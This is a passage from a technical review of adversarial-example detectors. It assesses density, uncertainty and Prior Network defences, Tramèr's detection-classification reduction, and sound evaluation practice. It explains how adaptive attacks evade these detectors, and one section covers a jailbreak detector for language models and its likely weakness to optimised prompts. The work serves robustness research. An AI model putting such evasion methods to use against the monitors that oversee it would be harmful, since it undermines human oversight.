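| BIM | 90.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ILCM | 96.2% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| JSMA | 97.7% | 99.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| C&W | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| C&W, high confidence | 91.1% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 91.8% |

Reverse cross-entropy helped most on the high-confidence attack, which is also the kind that defeated LID. Carlini and Wagner found that density failed on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, but here, with ordinary training, it detected C&W inputs on another ResNet with a ROC-AUC of 95.3%. The type of network alone therefore cannot explain the failure they found.

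Pang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method for the adaptive attack. The table gives their distortions converted to the $L_2$ distances used elsewhere, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of altered images whose density did not reach the attack's target, the median density of the training data.

| Data set | Training | Mean distortion | Below median density |
|---|---|---|---|
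| MNIST | ordinary | 1.9 | 1% |
| MNIST | reverse | 3.5 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.27 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | reverse | 0.85 | 12% |

Reverse cross-entropy nearly doubled the distortion on MNIST and tripled it on CIFAR-10. These improvements are larger in relative terms than those of most detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested. The 77% means that most of the MNIST images missed the attack's own target, so a better attack might succeed more often, perhaps with more distortion. It does not mean that the detector caught 77% of the images, because the attack's target was the median, which is stricter than a practical threshold.

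Pang and colleagues conclude that attackers have to add "macroscopic noises" that people can see. This is believable for MNIST, where the typical change to a pixel was about 12% of its range. On CIFAR-10 it was only 1.5%, below the 2% that Carlini and Wagner considered imperceptible. Noise concentrated in a few places could still be visible, but the average distortion is not evidence that a person would reliably notice it.

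The same adversarial inputs transferred poorly. Fewer than half of those made on the ResNet-32 fooled a ResNet-56 on MNIST, and fewer than 15% did on CIFAR-10. But the attack minimized the distortion needed to fool one known network. An attacker without access to the target network could accept more distortion to improve transfer, as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout.

### Vision-language models

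Hasanebrahimi and colleagues based their detector, GeoDetect, on their theorem about distances between embeddings. It applies four density-like scores to vision-language models: kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance and the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. For every score except Mahalanobis distance, GeoDetect compares an image's embedding with a random batch of clean ones. It doesn't use the predicted class, so it also works for tasks without classes, such as finding the photograph that matches a caption.

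The experiments used CLIP, which produces separate embeddings for images and text, and ALBEF, which also fuses the two into one representation. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The table gives ROC-AUCs on ImageNet for attacks on the image embedding and for one attack on ALBEF's fused representation. The CLIP version uses a ResNet-50 to process images.

| Score | CLIP, image embedding | ALBEF, image embedding | ALBEF, fused representation |
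|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.72% | 96.78% | 66.83% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.65% | 98.60% | 51.92% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.62% | 99.94% | 81.41% |
| LID | 99.31% | 91.85% | 78.77% |

All four scores did well when the attack targeted the image embedding. At a threshold that detected 95% of adversarial images, kernel density flagged 7% of clean images for CLIP, but 82% when the attack targeted ALBEF's fused representation. This is probably because density, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance use only the image encoder's output, which such an attack is less likely to disturb. LID also uses the fused representation, but it was not the best score.

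ImageNet was the hardest of the five classification data sets. On CIFAR-10, every score reached at least 99% against every attack on these two models. But Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used only clean images as negatives, so they didn't measure how often harmless noise would set off the detector.

The adaptive attack subtracted a multiple of the detector's score from the loss it maximised. The attacker knew the model and the score but used a different batch of clean images than the detector did. The table shows ROC-AUCs for attacks on the image embedding, using two collections of captioned photographs. CLIP-ViT processes images with a transformer instead of a ResNet.

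| Model | Data set | Neighbours, unaware | Neighbours, adaptive | LID, unaware | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ResNet | Flickr30k | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP-ResNet | COCO | 99.97% | 74.47% | 99.54% | 93.14% |
| CLIP-ViT | Flickr30k | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| CLIP-ViT | COCO | 100% | 68.44% | 99.98% | 83.82% |
| ALBEF | Flickr30k | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
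| ALBEF | COCO | 98.54% | 71.53% | 91.80% | 89.86% |

The figures do not support the conclusion of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues that GeoDetect "remains robust" and still reliably distinguishes adversarial from clean inputs on all models. The nearest-neighbour score fell to between 51% and 74%, and for ALBEF on Flickr30k it was hardly better than chance. LID held up better on COCO, but for CLIP-ViT on Flickr30k it ranked the adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean one in more than two-thirds of random pairs.

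Even these results may be too favourable to the detector. When the attack targeted ALBEF's fused representation on Flickr30k, LID's ROC-AUC rose from 74% to 90% after the attacker adapted. An adaptive attacker can always use the original attack, so adapting should never make detection easier. The adaptive attack was evidently far from optimal, perhaps because it gave the detector's score a fixed weight of 0.1, whereas a determined attacker would try many values. The adaptive tests on ALBEF also used smaller batches than the ordinary ones, so the two ROC-AUCs are not strictly comparable.

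Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also describe GeoDetect as robust to an attack that alternates between fooling the model and fooling the detector. But they call the results in the table robust too, so the description is not much reassurance. The adaptive tests in the table do not cover kernel density or Mahalanobis distance. Kernel density probably has a similar weakness to the nearest-neighbour score, because the two rank inputs in nearly the same way when the bandwidth is small.

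### Language models

Researchers have also applied density-like scores to language models, usually to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Unlike an adversarial image, a jailbreak need not be a slight change to a harmless input, and the attacker wants a particular answer rather than a wrong label.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) computes several features from the activations in different layers of a language model and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the average over legitimate prompts. The features vary by very different amounts and are strongly correlated across layers, so a Euclidean distance would count the same deviation several times. Legitimate prompts include openly harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so the detector looks for prompts that affect the model in an unusual way and leaves the model to refuse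 the harmful requests.

Estimating the covariance is difficult when there are few prompts to learn from. If there are fewer prompts than features, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and even with somewhat more prompts, small errors in the matrix can become large errors in the distance. *Revisiting JBShield* uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the measured covariance $S$ with

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\, v\, I,$$

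where $v$ is the average variance of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and the data determine the weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature combination has a measured variance of 0.001 and $v = 1$. With $\rho = 0.1$, its variance becomes about 0.1, so an ordinary deviation in that direction no longer dominates the score.

The paper reports that distances for its own optimised jailbreak prompts were clearly separate from those for legitimate prompts, and that the detector also worked well on other types of jailbreak. As with images, good separation on existing attacks is weak evidence that the detector would work against an attacker who optimises prompts to evade it.

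## Do better uncertainty estimates hold up against an attacker who knows them?

Monte Carlo dropout is a crude approximation of a Bayesian posterior, so its failure against adaptive attackers might come from the approximation rather than from using uncertainty to detect attacks. Researchers have since tried more accurate Bayesian methods, networks trained to give high uncertainty on adversarial inputs, and combinations of several uncertainty measures. More accurate inference gives some protection on small data sets, but attackers have at least partly evaded every method tested against attacks on its uncertainty estimates.

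### A model with no adversarial inputs

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a sufficiently good Bayesian network cannot have adversarial inputs. They count an input as adversarial if a slight alteration moves it from one confident label to another, or if it is nonsensical and far from the training data but still gets a confident label. A wrong label with low confidence doesn't count, because the system could reject the input, so the theorem covers detection as well as classification.

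The model has to meet two conditions:

- Its output must stay the same under every transformation that preserves the true label, such as shifting a digit slightly.
- Its uncertainty must exceed a fixed level everywhere except close to the training examples and their transformed versions.

The proof for two classes is short. Let $p$ be the average probability of class 1 over the posterior, and call a prediction confident if $p$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$. The model labels every training example, and every transformed version of it, with complete certainty. Because $p$ changes continuously with the input, each of these examples has a ball around it in which the model confidently predicts the same label. Outside the balls, the second condition requires the mutual information $\mathcal{I}$ to exceed $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$.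 Mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy, so

$$H(p) \ge \mathcal{I} > H(\epsilon) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon < p < 1-\epsilon.$$

An input inside a ball therefore gets the label of the example at the centre, and the model's uncertainty is high for any input outside all the balls.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the mutual information outside the balls must exceed 0.33. If each network drawn from the posterior puts all its probability on one class, this requires more than one in ten networks to predict a different class from the majority.

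The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The balls are the places near the training data where the model is confident, and the condition rules out confidence anywhere else. Gal and Smith also say they have not proved that such a network exists.

Without the first condition, a model could be safe by rejecting almost everything. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects any input beyond a small distance from its training data has no adversarial inputs, but it rejects many natural images too. Gal and Smith use Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres to show how the first condition helps. If rotation cannot change the model's output, one training point per sphere is enough, because every other point on that sphere is a rotated copy of it.

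### Which conditions real networks fail

Nobody can list every transformation that preserves the label of a photograph, so we can't be certain that any image classifier meets the first condition. Gal and Smith consider this the smaller problem, because existing networks are accurate and confident on ordinary test images. But that is weak evidence about the changes an attacker looks for, since Gilmer and colleagues' network was also accurate on ordinary test points and still had adversarial inputs.

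Gal and Smith mainly blame inference, because the uncertainty from approximations such as dropout does not rise fast enough away from the data. They tested a better method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws networks from the posterior itself instead of fitting a simpler distribution to it. HMC becomes exact as the number of draws grows, but in practice it is limited to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

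They built a data set for which they could calculate the true density of each image. They compressed MNIST digits to two numbers each, placed a small Gaussian bump on every 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 random points from the resulting distribution into images. The HMC network's uncertainty correlated strongly with the true density, and attacks on an ordinary network moved images to regions of low density.

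They then attacked both networks with MIM, the momentum version of BIM. The table compares how often the attack and random noise of the same size changed the label.

| Limit per pixel | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The HMC network resisted the attack much better, but it handled noise worse. At the larger limit, its average predictive entropy was 0.59 for attacked images and 0.53 for noisy ones, so a detector based on entropy would have had trouble telling them apart. The attack used only one random network for each gradient step. It was not an adaptive attack on a detector, because it was not designed to lower the uncertainty.

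Gal and Smith also tested a practical compromise, pooling five dropout networks, on photographs of cats and dogs. This raised the ROC-AUC of mutual information from 63% to 77%, but the attacker again targeted only the label.

### Confident mistakes with low uncertainty

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) did target the uncertainty, in attacks on a Gaussian process classifier. This classifier learns a probability distribution over functions directly, without dropout. Its uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, whereas a Bayesian neural network's is so irregular that an attacker may struggle to optimise against it.

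For each input $x$, they searched for the smallest change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta) > 0.95,\quad \mathrm{unc}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{unc}(x).$$

The altered input must get the wrong label with high confidence, and the model must be no more uncertain about it than about the original.

They trained on 750 examples for each of five two-class tasks: spam detection, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items. The attack succeeded every time, although the confidence was often about 94.8%, just short of the target. On the digits, the uncertainty condition barely increased how much the attacker had to change the input. The average change per feature stayed at 0.053 for 1 versus 9 and rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3 versus 8. By comparison, Carlini and Wagner needed 80% more distortion to evade dropout uncertainty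 on MNIST.

This may be partly because the attack already required high confidence, which tends to come with low uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner's baseline only had to cross the decision boundary, so the two increases are not directly comparable.

The same inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks that were not used to create them. These networks were usually uncertain when they misclassified C&W inputs, but often confident when they misclassified inputs from the new attack. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. For neural networks, they report mainly histograms and no detection rates, so their evidence shows that evasion is possible but not how often it works.

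Some of the same researchers had reported more hopeful results a year earlier. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that even simple thresholds on a Gaussian process's uncertainty rejected adversarial inputs in many scenarios. The 2018 attack explicitly limited uncertainty, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Mistakes in earlier tests

Some of the evidence in favour of Bayesian detectors came from faulty code. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the program behind Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment and found three errors:

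- The network used statistics from the test batch, so an image's score could depend on the other images in the batch.
- The program cropped the noisy images incorrectly.
- The attack applied the softmax twice. A second softmax turns probabilities of 100% and 0% into 73% and 27%, which flattens the loss and weakens the attack.

The network accepted the noisy images but rejected the clean and adversarial ones, which made the ROC curves look too good. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. Smith and Gal's ROC-AUCs of 66% to 73% on BIM and MIM are therefore not reliable evidence that dropout detects attacks.

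Feng and colleagues found similar problems in work on classification. Two earlier papers had reported that an HMC network still labelled 97% of MNIST digits correctly under PGD. In those papers' code, very large logits caused numerical overflow, so the attack's gradient was zero for many images. Once this and the double softmax were fixed, accuracy fell to 2.2%.

### Four kinds of Bayesian network under attack

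Feng and colleagues then ran their own detection test with four inference methods. Besides HMC and dropout, they used parameter-space variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution to the functions the network can compute.

Their adaptive attack, PGD+, took 40 steps to change the label, then another 40 to lower the predictive entropy. Both stages limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Each step used the average prediction of ten networks drawn from the approximate posterior.

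Half of the test inputs were clean and half adversarial. The detector rejected the most uncertain inputs first, and Feng and colleagues averaged the accuracy on the remaining inputs over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean input right and every adversarial one wrong, random rejection scores 50%. Feng and colleagues calculated a possible range of 12.5% to 87.5% by assuming that accuracy changes linearly up to a rejection rate of 50%. But when the detector rejects a share $r$ of the inputs, all of them adversarial, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.25$ that is 67%, whereas the linear assumption gives 75%. The correct range is about 15% to 85%.

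| Inference method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | – | – |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Parameter-space | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Function-space | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Dropout and the two variational methods scored below 50% even against ordinary PGD, which makes no use of the detector. Their uncertainty estimates were lower for the adversarial inputs than for the clean ones, as with BIM-B in Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

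HMC stayed above chance on MNIST, contrary to Feng and colleagues' statement that all methods came close to the worst possible score. On Fashion-MNIST it fell below chance but still did clearly better than the other three methods. The researchers did not run HMC on CIFAR-10.

PGD+ was not an optimal attack, since on MNIST it was slightly less effective than plain PGD against dropout. A better attack might therefore lower HMC's score further.

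The distortion limits were also loose. Shifting every pixel of a digit by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ distance of 8.4, more than twice what Carlini and Wagner needed to evade dropout uncertainty. These results therefore don't show how much extra distortion an attacker who has to keep the change small would need to evade HMC.

An attacker can also hide unfamiliar images. Feng and colleagues gave the MNIST networks pictures of clothing that had been altered only to lower the uncertainty. The score fell from 83.9% to 20.0% for dropout and to 47.2% for HMC. For a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 and given altered pictures of house numbers, the score fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, about as low as it can go.

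### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

With a Bayesian method, one hopes that uncertainty will be high away from the training data. A Prior Network instead uses training examples to learn where to be uncertain. It outputs a distribution over class probabilities. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) used this distribution to look for attacks.

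The distribution is a Dirichlet, which has one positive number $\alpha_c$ per class. The network computes it from the logits $z_c$ as $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, and the predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$ values. These are the same probabilities as the softmax gives, but the sum carries extra information. With three classes, $\alpha = (1,1,1)$ and $\alpha = (30,30,30)$ both give each class a predicted probability of a third. Under the first, every combination of class probabilities is equally likely, which suits an unfamiliar input. Under the second, the class probabilities are almost certainly close to a third each, which suits an ambiguous input. Mutual information is high for the first and close to zero for the second, and the network can compute it in a single run.

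The network learns to produce a sharp Dirichlet for normal images and a flat one for a chosen set of unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. They trained a second version to give high uncertainty on FGSM inputs as well.

The measure used is the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the label and pass the detector. The detector's threshold is set so that this rate equals the share of natural images it rejects. If every attack changes the label and the detector does no better than chance, the rate is 50%.

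Dropout did no better than an ordinary network's entropy against attackers who ignored the detector. BIM and MIM had joint success rates above 90% against both, so the detectors ranked most adversarial inputs as less suspicious than natural ones. The rate reached 80% against the basic Prior Network, but never exceeded about 15% against the version trained on FGSM inputs.

The adaptive attack swapped the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If the network gave an image 90% for cat and 8% for dog, the attacker searched for a version that got 8% for cat and 90% for dog. This leaves the entropy unchanged, so the attack would pass even a detector that flags both unusually low and unusually high uncertainty.

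This attack produced the label the attacker wanted almost every time on the ordinary network, but 45% and 40% of the time on the two Prior Networks. Their ROC-AUCs fell by about ten percentage points. Malinin and Gales conclude that, with suitable measures of uncertainty, attacks are "not a great security concern", but they call for tests with stronger attacks.

### Stronger tests of Prior Networks

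Malinin and Gales's 2019 follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, gives a reason to distrust those first results by showing that the 2018 attack on Prior Networks was weak. That attack swapped the $\alpha$ values, which constrains the whole Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales found that it was harder to optimise and less effective than an attack that swaps only the predicted probabilities.

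The 2019 work also changed the training loss. When an image could equally be either of two classes, the original loss pushes the network towards two separate Dirichlet peaks at once. A single Dirichlet can cover both only by spreading out, so the output resembles the one for an unfamiliar image. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence fixes this. If the targets for the two classes are (101,1,1) and (1,101,1), the reversed loss leads to their average, (51,51,1), which represents high confidence that the image is ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, the classification error was 7.5% with the new loss and 14.7% with the old one.

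With the new loss, Malinin and Gales could also train the network to label adversarial inputs correctly while remaining uncertain about them, a form of adversarial training that teaches detection as well. For a ten-class problem, the targets might be 101 for the true class of a natural image and 2 for that of an adversarial one, with 1 for every other class. Dividing by the sum of the targets gives the true class a probability of 92% for the natural image and 18% for the adversarial one.

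Attacks of up to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 networks reached a joint success rate of 25% against the Prior Network, compared with 50% against an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and dropout versions of both. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks generated on a copy of the Prior Network, trained from different starting weights, failed entirely against the original.

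The comparison still gives the Prior Network an advantage. The attack fixes the predicted probabilities, which determine the entropy used to detect attacks on the ordinary networks. The Prior Network's detector uses mutual information, which also depends on the sum of the $\alpha$ values, and the attack does not control this sum. An attack that added a term for mutual information might succeed more often. Malinin and Gales claim only that their method makes attacks require more computation, and a determined attacker can usually run more than 1,000 steps.

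### Uncertainty with a learned measure of closeness

*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) keeps the two-part design of Feinman and colleagues but replaces the density score with a closeness score. A second network takes the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer as input and learns to predict the true class of clean, noisy and BIM images. The closeness score is the probability this network gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an altered 3 as an 8, the second network should still predict 3 and give 8 a low probability.

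A logistic regression combines closeness with four measures from 50 dropout runs: the variance between runs, the average variance within a run, the ratio of the two, and predictive entropy. The table gives ROC-AUCs for some of the attacks, with clean and noisy images as negatives.

| Data set and attack | Variance between runs | Closeness | All five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM, ε = 0.12 | 93% | 77% | 96% |
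| MNIST, BIM, ε = 0.30 | 60% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, ε = 0.04 | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W, ε = 0.04 | 93% | 80% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 71% | 55% | 72% |

On MNIST, uncertainty works best when BIM only just changes the label, and closeness when the attack pushes the image far past the boundary. Feinman and colleagues' two scores complemented each other similarly. The ROC-AUC for FGSM on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 72%, although Tuna and colleagues claim values of up to 99% regardless of the attack. Some results at small distortions are weak because the tests count an altered image as adversarial even if the classifier still labels it correctly.

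Tuna and colleagues did not test against an adaptive attacker. Their closeness score comes from an ordinary network, so it has a gradient that an attacker could use. Carlini and Wagner had easily evaded an earlier detector that also used hidden layers. Training on BIM inputs could make an attack somewhat harder, but nobody has measured this.

### An evidential detector

Evidential deep learning also produces a Dirichlet distribution in a single run. It treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each class, so uncertainty is high when the total evidence is low. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) applies it to features that describe how stable a classifier's prediction is, rather than to the image.

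Their system flips, warps, blurs, compresses and otherwise alters each image at random, then runs the classifier on every version. One feature is the share of versions whose label differs from the original's, and another is the share whose label differs from the most common one. If the classifier labels an image "cat" but labels seven of its ten altered versions "dog" and the other three "cat", these features are 0.7 and 0.3. The other features measure entropy and how much the activations in early and middle layers change. An evidential classifier then labels the image as clean or as one of five types of attack. A separate network sorts images into the same six categories.

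On Tiny ImageNet, the system had a ROC-AUC of 92.1% and an accuracy of 90.7% against types of attack that the detector was designed to recognise. The threat model gives the attacker full access to the classifier but does not include optimising against the detector. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. An adaptive attacker could average the loss over random alterations, much as Carlini and Wagner did over random dropout networks.

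### Is dropout to blame?

Dropout accounts for part of the weakness. In Feng and colleagues' adaptive tests, HMC scored 33 percentage points higher than dropout on MNIST and 12 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. Better inference therefore leaves fewer confident mistakes for an attacker to find, as Gal and Smith expected.

Replacing dropout with another uncertainty method does not solve the problem. Under PGD+, the two variational methods did worse than dropout on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) still fell below chance on Fashion-MNIST, and Grosse and colleagues evaded a Gaussian process's uncertainty every time.

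A likely reason is that even an exact posterior only describes which networks fit the training data, given the prior. If all these networks rely on the same faint pattern in the pixels, an attacker who changes that pattern fools them all without making their predictions disagree. This would also explain why inputs made to fool a Gaussian process also fooled Bayesian neural networks without raising their uncertainty.

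The larger weakness therefore seems to be using a classifier's own uncertainty to detect its mistakes. Prior Networks partly avoid this because they are trained on adversarial inputs as well as natural ones, but their advantage then depends on how well the training attacks represent those they will face.

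## How hard is detection in principle, and how should a detector be tested?

Researchers turned to detection because it looked easier than labelling adversarial inputs correctly, but Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is limited. Given a detector that withstands attacks up to some distortion, one can build a classifier that withstands half that distortion, although the classifier may be far too slow to run.

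### From a detector to a classifier and back

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels or rejects each input. The system is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within $\epsilon$. Rejecting the original counts as an error, since otherwise a system could succeed by rejecting everything.

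Suppose a system is robust on a photograph of a cat when no pixel changes by more than 8/255. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within 4/255 of the input for one that the system accepts, and output that image's label. If there is none, output a random label.

An attacker who changes each pixel of the cat photograph by at most 4/255 cannot fool this classifier. The search always succeeds, because the original photograph, which the system accepts, is within 4/255 of the altered one. Any image that the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the system must label it "cat". The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

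The converse builds a detector for 8/255 from a classifier that is robust at 4/255. The detector rejects an input if any image within 4/255 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker alters the cat image by 8/255 and the classifier labels the result "dog". The image halfway between the original and the altered image is within 4/255 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image "cat" because it is robust at that distance, so the detector rejects the altered image.

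This second construction rejects every natural image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly, so the detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Claiming that a detector is 90% accurate at 8/255 is therefore equivalent to claiming that a slow classifier is 90% accurate at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. Researchers would have treated a 90% classifier as a breakthrough and checked it closely, but they could accept the equivalent claim about a detector as ordinary progress.

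### What the reduction does not show

The result only links the difficulty of robust detection to that of robust classification. It does not prove that robust detection is impossible, and human vision suggests that robust classification is possible.

It also does not produce a usable classifier, because the second step has to search every image within a given distance, and no efficient method can do this reliably for a neural network. If slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, a good detector might exist without any breakthrough in practical classification.

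Tramèr doubts this but is not certain. His main reason is that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training can already make a network label all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, yet the network does much worse on new images. The reduction needs no extra training data, so a robust detector would imply a classifier that overcomes this lack of data by searching longer at test time.

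The theorem concerns the worst attack within a fixed distance, so a detector could still catch every attack in current use. That would be valuable to an operator whose attackers know nothing about the detector. The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The number of adjacent pixels an adversarial patch covers is not such a distance, so the theorem does not apply to printed patches like those Braunegg and colleagues photographed.

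### Published detectors and the best classifiers

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he started at 100% and subtracted the classifier's error rate, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks the detector missed. This gives a lower limit on the system's accuracy with detection, because one image can count as an error more than once. He then compared this limit with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the distortion.

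The published results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 results, including those for detectors by Miller, Raghuram and Roth and their respective colleagues.

| Detector | Distortion | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
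| Miller and colleagues | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | $L_2$, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so their results are weak evidence about the worst case. Raghuram and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, but their MNIST result is even harder to believe than the one in the table. They allowed an $L_2$ distortion of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom can replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector should flag.

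The 2017 detector exceeds the limit by only seven percentage points. The comparison is also rough, because 2.7 matches the average distortion of Feinman and colleagues' C&W inputs, not the maximum. But Carlini and Wagner later evaded dropout uncertainty on CIFAR-10 with an average distortion of 1.1, so the original results did not cover the worst attack within 2.7.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy under attack, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39% accuracy at a distortion of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both distortions were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

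Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the strongest detection results plausible. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, correctly labelled 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% accuracy under attack at the same distortion for the robust models it compares.

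Lee and colleagues' results imply that a classifier could reach 81% accuracy at 10/255. The leading network of 2026 is less accurate than that at 8/255, and allowing more distortion cannot raise its accuracy. A detector for attacks at 16/255, built from this network with the second construction, would accept and correctly label only about 74% of clean images.

### Why a weak test makes a detector look robust

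Passing a test that uses gradient descent shows only that one search failed to find a successful attack. The search can fail even when successful attacks are common.

One cause is an uninformative gradient. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or suffers from numerical errors. The attacker can run the defence normally but substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
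- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence is random. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, typically because the defence passes the input through a long chain of computations. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables or approximate the whole chain.

The table gives an example of each from their tests, with accuracy under the original evaluation and under their own attack. They limited the change to each pixel to 0.031, about 8/255.

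| Defence | Problem | Original attack | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel as a row of zeros and ones, with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| Move the image step by step towards a more likely one | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The researchers who proposed random resizing as a defense tested it by attacking a small, fixed set of resizings. They considered an attack on many more "computationally impossible", but averaging over random samples was enough to defeat it.

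A badly scaled objective can also make the search fail. If the loss in a C&W attack responds much more to changes in the image at some points than at others, no single constant $c$ can balance it against the distortion. A loss based on the softmax probability has this problem. With two classes, the probability changes at a rate of 0.105 per unit of logit difference when the logits differ by 2, but at a rate of about 0.000000002 when they differ by 20, which is some 50 million times smaller. A loss based on the logits themselves changes at the same rate in both cases.

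Carlini and Wagner blame this problem for the failure of their first attack on the dropout detector, which computed variance from probabilities. Against the density score, they first found an input that fooled the classifier, then altered it until the detector accepted it. Working in two stages let them choose a different constant for each.

Some results suggest that an attack has failed to search properly, such as a single gradient step beating many steps, an attacker without the network's weights doing better than one who has them, or random sampling finding adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses. In each case, the attacker with more options used them poorly, as some of the adaptive attacks on GeoDetect did.

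### What a sound evaluation reports

Carlini and Wagner and Athalye and colleagues make similar recommendations for testing a defence:

- State what the attacker knows and how much distortion is allowed, and claim a specific accuracy or increase in distortion under those conditions.
- Test strong iterative attacks, and not only FGSM or JSMA.
- Fix every detail of the defence, then design an attack against that exact version. If the defence changes, design a new attack.
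- Don't limit the attacker artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps.
- Report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.
- Test on more than MNIST.
- Release the code and, if possible, the trained network.

A standard set of strong attacks cannot replace an attack designed for the defence being tested. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse defence with an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, its usual set of attacks. An attack that replaced part of MeanSparse with a smooth approximation lowered this to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse below the leading network instead of above it.

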